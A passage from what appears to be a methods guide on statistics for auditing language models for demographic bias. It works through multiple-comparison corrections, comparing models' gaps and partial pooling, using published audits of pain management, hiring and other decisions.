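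*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for whether models cave in to users, shows how much this choice can matter. The paper applies Holm to three families of tests. One result, with p = 0.0059, fails when the family includes every contrast in the paper but passes when it includes only one primary test per model for each of the paper's two main questions. A p-value of 0.0059 passes Holm only if at most eight tests remain when the procedure reaches it. The paper adopts the narrower family because a correction should cover tests of separate claims and shouldn't penalize a hypothesis for being replicated. That principle is good, but an auditor who picks the family after seeing the p-values adds another forking path. Readers can judge the choice in this case because the paper also reports the results for the other families.

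Adding tests can also make a correction more lenient. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the contrast with p = 0.041 is not significant, because it has the sixth-smallest of 10 p-values and so its threshold is 0.030. Suppose the auditor adds 20 tests of undisputed differences, such as whether the model calls Emily "she", and all 20 have tiny p-values. The contrast now ranks 26th of 30, and its threshold rises to 26 × 0.05/30 = 0.043. It becomes significant, although the new tests provide no evidence about it.

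The most defensible family consists of every test that the auditor would have cited as evidence for the same claim. If she would announce that "the model disadvantages Black applicants" after a significant result on any one of ratings, salaries or rankings, all three tests belong in the family. But if she will make the claim only when all three are significant, she doesn't need to correct, because three false positives at once are less likely than one.

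Large audits often have families of tests at several levels. Abeliuk and colleagues compared the words that models use with different users. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the words within each comparison, but not across their nine domains, models or other measures, and they treated patterns across domains as descriptive. They recommend a hierarchical procedure for future audits, in which the auditor first tests broad groups of hypotheses, then tests the hypotheses within a group only if the group's test is significant.

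### The pain-management audit

Richard Young and Alice Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, from November 2026, gives opposite answers under two families of tests. In the United States, patients from racial minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and the audit tested whether models show the same disparity. Each model read a medical case, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The patient had one of eight identities (a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman), conveyed by either a label or a name. Young and Matthews compared the other seven identities with the White man on the same case.

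In their first study, they ran four small models on six cases they had drafted with the help of a language model. They removed the patient's own pain rating from the cases after a pilot in which the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of answers. Of the study's 112 comparisons, one had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. Google's Gemma 3 rated Hispanic women's pain 0.117 points higher than White men's (p = 0.015), but Holm's correction raised the p-value to 0.103.

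When names were the cue, Gemma rated every other identity slightly higher than the White man. One of the two White men's names seems to explain this. The other identities averaged 0.133 points higher than "Greg Baker" but only 0.010 higher than "Todd Walsh". Young and Matthews did not test this difference formally. If they had used only "Greg Baker", they might have reported that the model gives less weight to a White man's pain than to everyone else's.

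The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model with one reasoning setting. It added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a clinician-written set of questions about whether to offer an opioid and at what dose.

| Cases | Configurations | Cues | Outcomes | Identities compared with the White man | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six drafted cases | 24 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 672 |
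| 50 Q-Pain cases | 17 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 714 |
| Total | | | | | 1,386 |

Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05 before correction. Young and Matthews first applied the Holm correction separately to the comparisons for the seven identities within each combination of configuration, case set, cue and outcome, which left six significant. None remained significant when they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 1,386 together.

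All six comparisons that remained significant after correction came from Q-Pain cases with explicit labels, and all favoured Black patients. The last column estimates the uncorrected p-value by dividing the corrected one by Holm's multiplier.

| Model | Outcome | Patient | Difference from White man | Holm p-value | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Pain rating | Black woman | +0.173 points | 0.005 | 0.0007 |
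| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Pain rating | Black man | +0.147 points | 0.011 | 0.0016 |
| gpt-oss 120B, low effort | Pain rating | Black woman | +0.160 points | 0.011 | 0.0016 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Pain rating | Black man | +0.150 points | 0.014 | 0.0020 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Opioid offered | Black man | +10.3 percentage points | 0.028 | 0.0040 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Opioid offered | Black woman | +10.0 percentage points | 0.047 | 0.0078 |

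In a family of seven, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/7 = 0.0071, and five of the six meet that threshold. The sixth passes only because Holm compares the second smallest p-value with 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Under Bonferroni, its corrected p-value would be about 0.055.

In a family of 1,386, the i-th smallest p-value has to be at or below i × 0.000036 to pass. Beam's p-value of 0.0007 could pass only if about 20 comparisons had p-values that low, and it was the only one. Leaving out the 672 comparisons from the six drafted cases, which had no chance of surviving either correction, would raise the threshold to i × 0.00007, and the six survivors would still fail.

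The right family depends on who is asking. A hospital that already uses Beam cares about 42 of the Q-Pain comparisons, one for each combination of seven identities, three outcomes and two cues. In that family, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value for Beam's rating of Black women is about 42 × 0.0007 = 0.03. A journalist who searches all 17 configurations for the most biased one has a family of 714 comparisons, and the corrected p-value for the same rating is about 0.5.

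The six survivors are also roughly what chance would produce. Of the study's 198 families of seven, the 96 based on the drafted cases couldn't produce a survivor, because a test on six cases cannot give a p-value below 2/64 = 0.031. Each of the other 102 has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, so chance would produce false positives in up to about five families on average. The six survivors came from five families.

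The direction of these findings is harder to attribute to chance. If they were all due to chance, only about one in seven would show a Black patient rated higher or offered an opioid more often, because two of the seven identities are Black and half of chance differences are upward. With explicit labels, Black patients also received higher pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations. But the median gap was only 0.03 points, all the configurations were tested on the same 50 cases, and several share the same underlying model. The consistent direction is a good reason to test new cases, but it doesn't establish that these models favour Black patients.

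### Why 25 significant results can't be compared with 69

Young and Matthews found 25 positive results in 1,386 tests, and they rightly report that number without a chance benchmark. If every test had a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,386 tests would produce 69 on average, and comparing 25 with 69 might wrongly suggest that the models are even fairer than chance.

Part of the problem is that all seven comparisons in a set use the same answers about the White man. If identity made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all seven would point the same way in only 1.6% of sets. With the shared reference, they point the same way whenever the White man's average is the highest or lowest of the eight, which would happen 25% of the time. In the first study, for instance, two of the models recommended strong opioids less often for all seven other identities when names were the cue. The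 shared reference makes false positives cluster, as in the design with 2,800 tests, so their number can be far above or below the average.

The average number of p-values expected to fall below 0.05 by chance is also lower than 69. On the six drafted cases, a p-value below 0.05 requires all six differences to point the same way, which happens by chance at most 3.1% of the time. This reduces the expected total to 57 or fewer. Many Q-Pain comparisons involved almost no changed answers and so cannot reach significance, which lowers the total further. A proper benchmark would require repeatedly shuffling the eight identities within each case, using the same shuffle for every outcome, and counting the p-values below 0.05 after each shuffle.

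The number of results that survive correction also depends on random error in the p-values. One corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between interim runs on the same data, which would have added one result to the count. For a corrected p-value near 0.05 in a family of seven, the standard error is about 0.006 with the 10,000 sign flips used in those runs and about 0.001 with the 200,000 used in the final analysis.

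Neither study was preregistered, so no plan tells a reader whether the family of seven or the family of 1,386 should decide.

Their noise-floor results agree with the study-wide correction. On the Q-Pain cases with labels, rerunning an identical prompt with a new random seed changed the pain rating 3% of the time for Gemma 3 and 50% of the time for Ministral 3. Changing the identity as well gave 4% and 50%. Across all models, cues and outcomes on Q-Pain, changing the identity raised the rate of changed answers by a median of 0.5 percentage points. A small increase in any flip rate can come from a larger change in the underlying probabilities, and this one could reflect a change of 7 points in the chance of a yes.

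The comparison is valid only if the seeds match. On the drafted cases with labels, Ministral's rating changed in 35% of reruns with a new seed, but in only 5% of pairs with different identities and the same seed. Comparing those figures would wrongly suggest that changing the patient's race makes the model more stable. When Young and Matthews changed both the identity and the seed, the rate was also 35%.

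### Five findings in 720 tests, and 111 in 400

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), models answered multiple-choice questions after being told to act as a person of a particular sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The researchers compared accuracy between pairs of personas in 720 tests across four models and 18 subjects. Five were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction.

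Sorokovikova and colleagues corrected within each type of persona because they didn't intend to compare across types. They appear to have multiplied p-values by six for ethnicity, three for migrant status and one for sex, separately for each model and subject. Such small families offer little protection across 216 sets of tests. With a family of 720, a p-value would have to be below 0.00007 to be significant. The test uses only questions that one persona gets right and the other gets wrong, and with five such questions its exact version can't give a p-value below 0.0625. But the choice of family hardly matters here, because the five significant results are far fewer than the 36 that 720 tests could produce by chance. The paper concludes that the differences show no consistent direction.

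In a second experiment, the models judged whether a user's answer was correct. The researchers did not correct these tests for multiple comparisons because they compared only men with women. But even one comparison produces many tests when the auditor repeats it for several models and for both right and wrong answers. The direction of the results supports their finding, because in every significant result the model accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong.

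The paper's third experiment asked for advice on what salary to request. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were significant, and the paper mentions no correction. Chance alone would produce about 20, so roughly 18% (20/111) of the findings at most are false. A correction would remove some of the weaker findings, but chance could not account for all 111. Without a correction, a reader who picks a single significant pair, such as the advice that one model gives Black and White engineers, has perhaps a one-in-six chance of picking a false positive.

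### A correction applied to the wrong question

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, asked how models explain success and failure. A prompt might describe a Chinese student who wins a mathematics competition and ask whether the reason was effort, ability, an easy task or luck. For each group, they added the probabilities of effort and ability and subtracted those of difficulty and luck. They then tested whether the result differed from zero. Because they had run so many t-tests, they recalculated them with both Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm:

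| Model | Tests | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 1,080 | 868 | 858 | 699 |
| Qwen 32B | 1,080 | 866 | 859 | 705 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 780 | 678 | 674 | 611 |
| Total | 2,940 | 2,412 (82%) | 2,391 (81%) | 2,015 (69%) |

Benjamini–Hochberg removed only 21 of the 2,412 findings, while Holm removed about 400. These totals add up separate corrections for nationality, race and religion. When four-fifths of the tests are significant, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the last of them is about 0.04, barely stricter than 0.05. Holm removed more because it limits the chance of even one false positive. Raj and colleagues base their claims mainly on the Benjamini–Hochberg results and report Holm as a stricter check.

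These tests cannot show demographic bias under any correction. A score above zero means only that the model prefers effort and ability as explanations for that group. If a model gave every group a score of 0.4, all the tests could be significant even though the model treated the groups the same. To test for bias, the researchers would have to compare the groups' scores with each other and correct those comparisons. Before choosing a correction, an auditor should check that the test would not flag a model that treats all groups the same.

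### Should auditors correct at all?

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against routine correction in 1990, in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. In his view, researchers who correct treat chance as the first explanation for whatever they observe, whereas science is based on the assumption that nature follows regular laws. Correction also prevents false positives only by making researchers miss real effects. He argued that researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong so that they don't miss important ones.

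The argument about missed effects has real force for bias audits, where a missed effect can mean that an employer goes on rejecting people because of their names. Suppose an audit has 36 contrasts, six of which are real, and each real one has an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. These are the average numbers of errors:

| | False alarms | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.5 | 1.2 |
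| Bonferroni | 0.04 | 3.9 |

The correction prevents about 1.5 false alarms and adds 2.7 missed harms, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm is nearly twice as bad as a missed harm. But if only one of the 36 contrasts is real, the correction prevents 1.7 false alarms and adds about 0.45 missed harms, so it is worthwhile unless a missed harm is almost four times as bad as a false alarm. Much of the dispute is therefore about how common real effects are. Rothman was thinking of fields in which they are common. They were rare or tiny in the pain-management audit but appeared throughout the salary experiment.

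Another objection is that families are arbitrary. In 1998, Thomas Perneger complained in the *British Medical Journal* that the interpretation of a finding should not depend on how many other tests a researcher ran. In the Beam result, it does, because the same data give a corrected p-value of 0.005, 0.03 or 0.5 depending on the family. And if an auditor has to correct for the other tests in her paper, it isn't obvious why she can ignore the tests in her previous paper, or those that another auditor ran on the same model.

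Defenders of correction have good replies to most of these objections. Holm's guarantee holds however many contrasts are real, so it doesn't assume that every difference is due to chance. As for the objection that families are arbitrary, the number of tests matters because the auditor selects which results to report. Someone who reads about Beam because it was the most striking of 714 results needs to know about the other 713, but someone who asked only about Beam doesn't. An auditor can limit the arbitrariness by naming the family in her plan and publishing every uncorrected p-value, so that readers interested in a different claim can use a different family.

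The cost in missed effects is also smaller for language models than it was for the studies Rothman had in mind, because an auditor can often collect more data. The table takes a contrast that has an 80% chance of detection on its own and shows what happens under Bonferroni:

| Tests in the family | Threshold | Chance of detection | Sample needed to restore 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 1 × |
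| 7 | 0.0071 | 54% | 1.6 × |
| 36 | 0.0014 | 35% | 2.1 × |
| 1,386 | 0.000036 | 9% | 3.2 × |

Moving from one test to 1,386 requires about three times the sample. In an audit of employers, that could mean years of extra work. Extra answers from a language model cost little; Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for all the answers they analysed from commercial providers. But the sample here is counted in names, résumés or medical cases, and 160 clinician-written cases are much harder to obtain than three times as many answers.

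Greenland and Robins replied to Rothman in 1991 that a researcher can often do better by estimating all the effects together with partial pooling. Pooling changes the estimates themselves, so it also reduces the exaggeration of whichever result looks largest.

### Matching the error rate to the use

An auditor who is screening for leads can tolerate false positives because she will test every lead again. She can use Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% or 20%, or no correction at all, as long as she reports how many comparisons she made. The 25 significant results in the pain-management audit would make a reasonable list to retest on new cases. Correcting for 1,386 tests would have left none of them to follow up.

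An auditor who plans to make a public accusation should control the chance of even one false finding, using Holm's method or label shuffling, because a single false finding can damage a company and make people doubt the next audit. The family of tests should include every contrast on which she could have based the accusation. If she found the result by screening, she can collect new names and cases and test only that contrast. She then needs no correction because the family contains only one test.

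The incentives reverse when an audit is used to clear a system for deployment. As with the 134 attributes in the health-care survey, a developer can "pass" by enlarging the family of tests. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference on its own, a Bonferroni correction for a family of 1,386 tests would make it miss that difference about 91% of the time. A lack of significant results after such a correction is therefore poor evidence of fairness. A useful rule, applied in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, is to draw a conclusion from a test only if it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a stated size at Holm's strictest threshold.

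Better still, the auditor can require evidence that every group's gap is smaller than a margin stated beforehand. She clears the system only if it passes the equivalence test for every group, so a developer who adds groups only makes it harder to clear. She can also run each test at 5% without a correction. If any group's true gap is at least as large as the margin, the chance of wrongly clearing the system is at most 5%, however many groups she tests.

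## Comparing models with one another

An employer choosing between two models wants to know which one is less biased. Suppose an auditor measures how much higher each model rates applicants with White names than the same applicants with Black names. Model A's gap is 0.10 points and model B's is 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.04. A's gap is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012) and B's is 1.0 (p = 0.32). The auditor might report that A is biased and B is not, and the employer might buy B.

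Neither test compares the two models. Their gaps differ by 0.06 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057, so the difference is about 1.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.29). If the two models had the same bias, the auditor would see a difference at least this large nearly 30% of the time.

The mistake is common enough that Gelman and Stern (2006) titled a paper *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. It also affects results far from the threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a result with p = 0.005, which most researchers would call strong, to one with p = 0.2, which most would ignore. They are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

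### Testing the difference

To compare the models, the auditor has to test the difference between their gaps:

z = (gap of A − gap of B) / √(SE of A² + SE of B²).

Statisticians call this an *interaction test*, because it checks whether the effect of the name depends on the model. The formula assumes that the two gaps have independent errors. In most audits they don't, since both models read the same résumés under the same names. If both models happen to like the name "Emily", both gaps will be too high, and that error cancels when the auditor subtracts one gap from the other. With a correlation r between the errors, the standard error of the difference is

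√(SE of A² + SE of B² − 2r × SE of A × SE of B).

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the difference | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 2.4 | 0.02 |

The auditor can compare models A and B without estimating r. For each pair of names, she subtracts B's gap from A's, then tests whether these differences average zero. With 40 pairs, she can run an ordinary t-test on the 40 differences.

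Two models can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers of a published audit often use is too strict. According to an article in *The Psychologist*, the combined width of two separate intervals is usually about 40% larger than the interval for the difference, if the effects are independent. With equal standard errors, two intervals stop overlapping only when the gaps are 3.9 standard errors apart, while the interaction test reaches significance at 2.8.

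### Fourteen models and the same job applications

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan compared fourteen models on the same applications. They took their design from a field experiment on human employers described in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). Gao, Jiang and Yan used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether they had a Black or a White name. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer each applicant a phone screen. In the table, a positive gap means that the model answered yes more often for applicants with White names.

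| Model | Release date in the paper | Said yes | Gap, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
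| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to 0.21 |
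| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, while all thirteen later models leaned towards Black names, nine of them significantly. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models with gender results significantly favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

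Gao and colleagues describe Claude 3 Haiku, with a gap of −0.35, as showing no significant gap, and Gemini-2.5-flash, with a gap of −0.37, as favouring Black names. They test each model against zero but never test one model against another, so the paper gives no support for treating these two differently. Some other pairs clearly differ. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini are 2.73 points apart, which is about 13 standard errors even if their errors are independent.

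The paper does correct across models. With fourteen tests for race, a Bonferroni correction requires p below 0.0036. Gemini (p = 0.041) and Grok (p = 0.019) fail, and the other seven significant leanings towards Black names survive. (For the thirteen gender tests, the paper gives a threshold of 0.005 where it should be 0.0038, but no result falls between the two.)

A bigger worry is that the standard errors may be too small, because Gao and colleagues resampled whole job postings, which does not account for the similarity between answers given under the same name. The lists they drew on contain 38 first names per race, so each name would appear on about 630 applications. If a model's true yes rate varied between names of the same race with a standard deviation of one percentage point, this would add 1 × √(2/38) = 0.23 points of error to every gap, more than the reported standard error of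 most models. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-31B would then no longer pass the corrected threshold, while GPT-3.5-turbo would still pass easily. The one-point figure is a guess, but the researchers could estimate the variation from their data.

Shared names also make agreement between models weaker evidence. Thirteen out of thirteen models leaning the same way is less decisive than it looks, because all thirteen were given the same applications. If the list of Black names happens to include a few that models in general favor, all thirteen gaps will shift together.

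The results for GPT-oss-120b are another reason for caution. Its rate of yes answers was 13% in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although both used applicants for the same jobs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Something other than the names must have changed between the two runs, and it had a far larger effect than any name did.

### One model from 2023

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias has changed direction "across model generations", and they suggest that newer post-training methods are responsible. The unit of observation for a claim about generations is the model, but only one of their models, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023. Its 24,024 pairs measure its own behavior very precisely but not how much other models of its generation varied.

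GPT-3.5-turbo's gap does stand out, at 3.7 standard deviations above the average for the later models (mean −0.79 points, standard deviation 0.79). But the model differs from them in more than age. It accepted 91% of applicants, more than any other model, so its gap reflects only how it treated the applicants it judged weakest, whereas the gap of a model that accepts half the applicants reflects its treatment of much stronger ones. The paper also cites an earlier audit by Veldanda and colleagues (2023), which found no detectable racial or gender bias in the models of that year. Gao and colleagues reasonably object that the résumés in that audit differed in more than their names, but they still have no second model from 2023 that favoured White names.

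The thirteen later models show no trend among themselves, though one would be expected if training had been steadily pushing models in one direction. The correlation between their release dates and gaps is about 0.1. The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 a year too early, but correcting this barely changes the figure. The paper also describes OpenAI's models as moving past a preference for Black names towards neutrality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini differ by 0.47 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 if their errors are independent, but they are one of 91 possible pairs. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

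Another of the paper's findings also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues report that models which favour White names also tend to favour men. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

The paper also compares GPT-3.5-turbo with human employers. It gives the gap in the field experiment as 1.6 points, which would make the model more biased than the employers. But Kline and colleagues report a gap of 2.1 points as their main result, which is nearly identical to the model's. The model's gap is proportionally much smaller, because the employers contacted only about 24% of applicants.

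An auditor who wants to study a trend needs several models from each period, preferably from several developers. Old models are hard to add later because providers withdraw them.

### Why rankings reward noise

Suppose that fourteen models all have the same true gap of 0.07 points in favour of White applicants, and that an auditor measures each gap with a standard error of 0.04 and independent errors. On average, the largest measured gap will be 0.14 and the smallest about zero. Roughly six of the fourteen will be statistically significant. The auditor could easily publish a chart that labels six models biased and eight fair, even though all fourteen have the same true gap.

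Models measured less precisely tend to rank at the extremes. If one of the fourteen models has twice the standard error of the others, it will come first or last about 42% of the time, compared with 14% if all were measured equally precisely. A small developer whose model got fewer tests is therefore more likely to be praised or blamed by chance.

Rankings are unreliable even when the models do differ. If their true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.04, the same as the standard error, the auditor will put about a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, or about 23 of the 91 pairs among fourteen models. The order may also change from one task to another, as it did in *BiAxisBias*.

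### How partial pooling works

Partial pooling reduces these errors by using the results for all the models to improve the estimate for each one. Extreme results are more likely than moderate ones to contain large errors, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly.

The usual version assumes that the models' true gaps follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a model's measured gap is y, with standard error s, the pooled estimate is

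(μ/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²),

an average of μ and y in which the more precise figure counts for more. Its standard deviation is 1/√(1/τ² + 1/s²).

If a model has a measured gap of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.06, and the true gaps in the audit centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.04, the measured gap gets a weight of 0.04²/(0.04² + 0.06²) = 0.31. The pooled estimate is then 0.31 × 0.15 = 0.046. The auditor can estimate the standard deviation of the true gaps from the audit itself. If the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 0.072 and each has a standard error of 0.06, subtracting the noise variance leaves 0.072² − 0.06² = 0.0016, whose square root is 0.04.

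A Bonferroni correction for fourteen models treats the same result quite differently:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Bonferroni for fourteen models | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.32 |
| Partial pooling | 0.046 | −0.02 to 0.11 |

Bonferroni correction and pooling both produce an interval that includes zero. Bonferroni widens the interval but leaves the estimate at 0.15, which is probably much too high. An employer who reads the Bonferroni row would have to take a gap of 0.30 seriously, though a gap of that size is hardly credible after pooling.

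Pooling makes little difference when the measurements are precise. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports standard errors between 0.1 and 0.25 points for its thirteen later models, while the spread of the true gaps is about 0.77. Pooling moves Claude 3 Haiku from −0.35 to −0.38 and Gemini from −0.37 to −0.39. Both intervals then lie just below zero, whereas only one did before pooling.

### Does pooling replace correction?

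Standard corrections for multiple comparisons guard against declaring an effect real when it is exactly zero. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue that social effects are hardly ever exactly zero. They would rather avoid getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size.

They tested the idea with a simulation based on a study of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools. They gave the schools true effects that varied less than the measurement error, generated data 1,000 times and compared all 28 pairs each time.

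| | Ordinary tests | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Share of all comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant differences in the right direction | 63% | 89% |

When they doubled the spread of the true effects, pooling found significant differences in 3% of comparisons instead of 0.5%, and 96% of these were in the right direction. Ordinary tests found significant differences in 12% of comparisons, with 86% in the right direction. The pooled analysis needed no separate correction for the number of comparisons. It pulled the schools' estimates together less because the data showed that the schools differed more.

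Pooling can even give more findings than a standard correction. Average mathematics scores differ a great deal between American states, and when Gelman and colleagues compared them, the pooled analysis showed a difference between more pairs of states than a procedure that limits the false discovery rate did.

Pooling works because a pooled estimate, unlike an ordinary one, already accounts for the luck involved in selecting a model for its large gap. If the assumed distribution is right, models with a measured gap of 0.15 have true gaps that average 0.046, whether a reader picks one at random or because it topped the ranking.

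The results therefore depend on the assumed distribution, and the auditor needs enough models to estimate it. With three models, the standard deviation of the measured gaps can easily fall anywhere from a sixth of its long-run value to nearly double it. With fourteen, the range is still wide, at roughly 0.6 to 1.4 times the long-run value, so the auditor should use an analysis whose final intervals account for uncertainty about the spread.

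The models must also be similar enough to share a distribution. For Gelman and colleagues, this means that nobody knows beforehand which effects should be larger. They warn against treating the 120 combinations of five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups as interchangeable effects. An auditor shouldn't pool gaps in salary offers with gaps in medical triage just because she collected both.

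Pooling causes the most serious problem when a single model is badly biased. Suppose one model has a measured gap of 0.30, all of it real, and the others are close to zero. With the spread of 0.04 and standard error of 0.06 used above, pooling would shrink that gap to 0.09, and the audit would hide the result the public most needs to know. The auditor can reduce this risk by assuming a distribution that allows for occasional extreme values, or by retesting the model until its standard error is small. She can also let the average depend on known features, such as the developer, so that the method pulls each model's estimate towards those of similar models.

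Gelman and colleagues concede that standard corrections make sense where many effects are zero, as in genetics, or very nearly zero, as in a study that claimed attractive parents have more daughters. Some bias audits are similar. In the pain-management audit, almost no results could be distinguished from chance. Pooling also doesn't guarantee a limit on the chance of a false accusation if the assumed distribution is wrong, whereas Holm's method does if the p-values are valid. An auditor who publishes estimates for many models should pool them, but if she plans to accuse one developer, she should also be able to show a corrected test.

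### Seventy decisions by Claude 2

The same method can pool scenarios instead of models. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used it in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* to study Claude 2, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had a language model propose 96 decisions that someone might delegate to a model, such as granting a visa or approving a refund, and kept 70 after checking them by hand. A yes always benefited the person concerned. They described that person with each combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts.

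They recorded the probability that Claude would say yes and converted it to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They analysed these with a mixed-effects model:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε.

Here β contains the average effects of age, gender and race across decisions, u contains each decision's departures from those averages, and ε is the residual. Because u includes a random slope for each combination of decision and demographic trait, the racial gap can be larger for loans than for visas. The mixed model treats the departures as draws from a common distribution, so it pulls an extreme result for a single decision towards the average.

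Tamkin and colleagues used a 60-year-old White man as the baseline. On their scale, a score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. When the prompt stated race and gender, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group, and it disfavoured people over 60. The preference for Black people over White people appeared in almost all of the 70 decisions. When names conveyed race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and significant for every group except Black people. Treating Black people as an exception could repeat the mistake described for models A and B, because a significant effect for Asian names and a non-significant one for Black names may not differ from each other.

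The elaborate statistical model was unnecessary for estimating the averages. The researchers got very similar estimates and error bars by averaging the gaps from the 70 decisions. Every decision had a complete set of prompts, so none was much noisier than the rest. Pooling matters more for estimating the gap in one particular decision.

Claude 2, a model from 2023, did not favour White people, which is also relevant to the supposed change between generations. This doesn't refute the claim, because the two audits used different tasks and the names in the Claude 2 audit had no significant effect for Black people. But it is a reason to doubt that GPT-3.5-turbo was representative of models from 2023.

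### Identifying the employers that discriminate

The field experiment by Kline and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues copied, shows how to compare many units when the aim is to single out some of them. Kline and colleagues sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies, up to 1,000 each, for jobs in different counties. Applicants with Black names heard back 2.1 percentage points less often than those with White names.

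Before singling out any company, they tested whether the companies' true gaps differed. They took each company's distance from the average gap, divided it by the company's standard error, squared the result and added up the squares. If all 108 companies had the same true gap, the total would be about 107. It was 276.5, far more than chance could explain. An auditor of fourteen models can run the same test before interpreting any of the 91 pairwise comparisons.

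They then subtracted the noise from the variance between companies, much as Lum and colleagues recommend, and found a true spread of 1.9 points. They checked this by comparing results from different waves of the experiment, whose errors were independent, and got nearly the same figure. For gender, the average gap was almost exactly zero, but the spread was 2.7 points because some companies favoured men and others women. Reporting only the average would have hidden these differences.

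If the distribution were a bell curve with a mean of 2.1 and a spread of 1.9, about 15 of the companies would favour Black applicants. Kline and colleagues tested for such companies and found no evidence of any, so they estimated the shape of the distribution from the data instead. They found that most companies discriminate mildly and a few severely, and that the worst fifth were responsible for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

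To identify individual companies, they limited the false discovery rate to 5%, using a method that also estimates how many companies don't discriminate at all. They classified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants but didn't publish their names. On average, at least 22 of those 23 should be correct. For gender, they could identify only one company, which discriminated against men, even though gender gaps varied more across companies than racial gaps did. They attribute this to a smaller share of companies discriminating by gender, which makes a large measured gap more likely to be due to chance.

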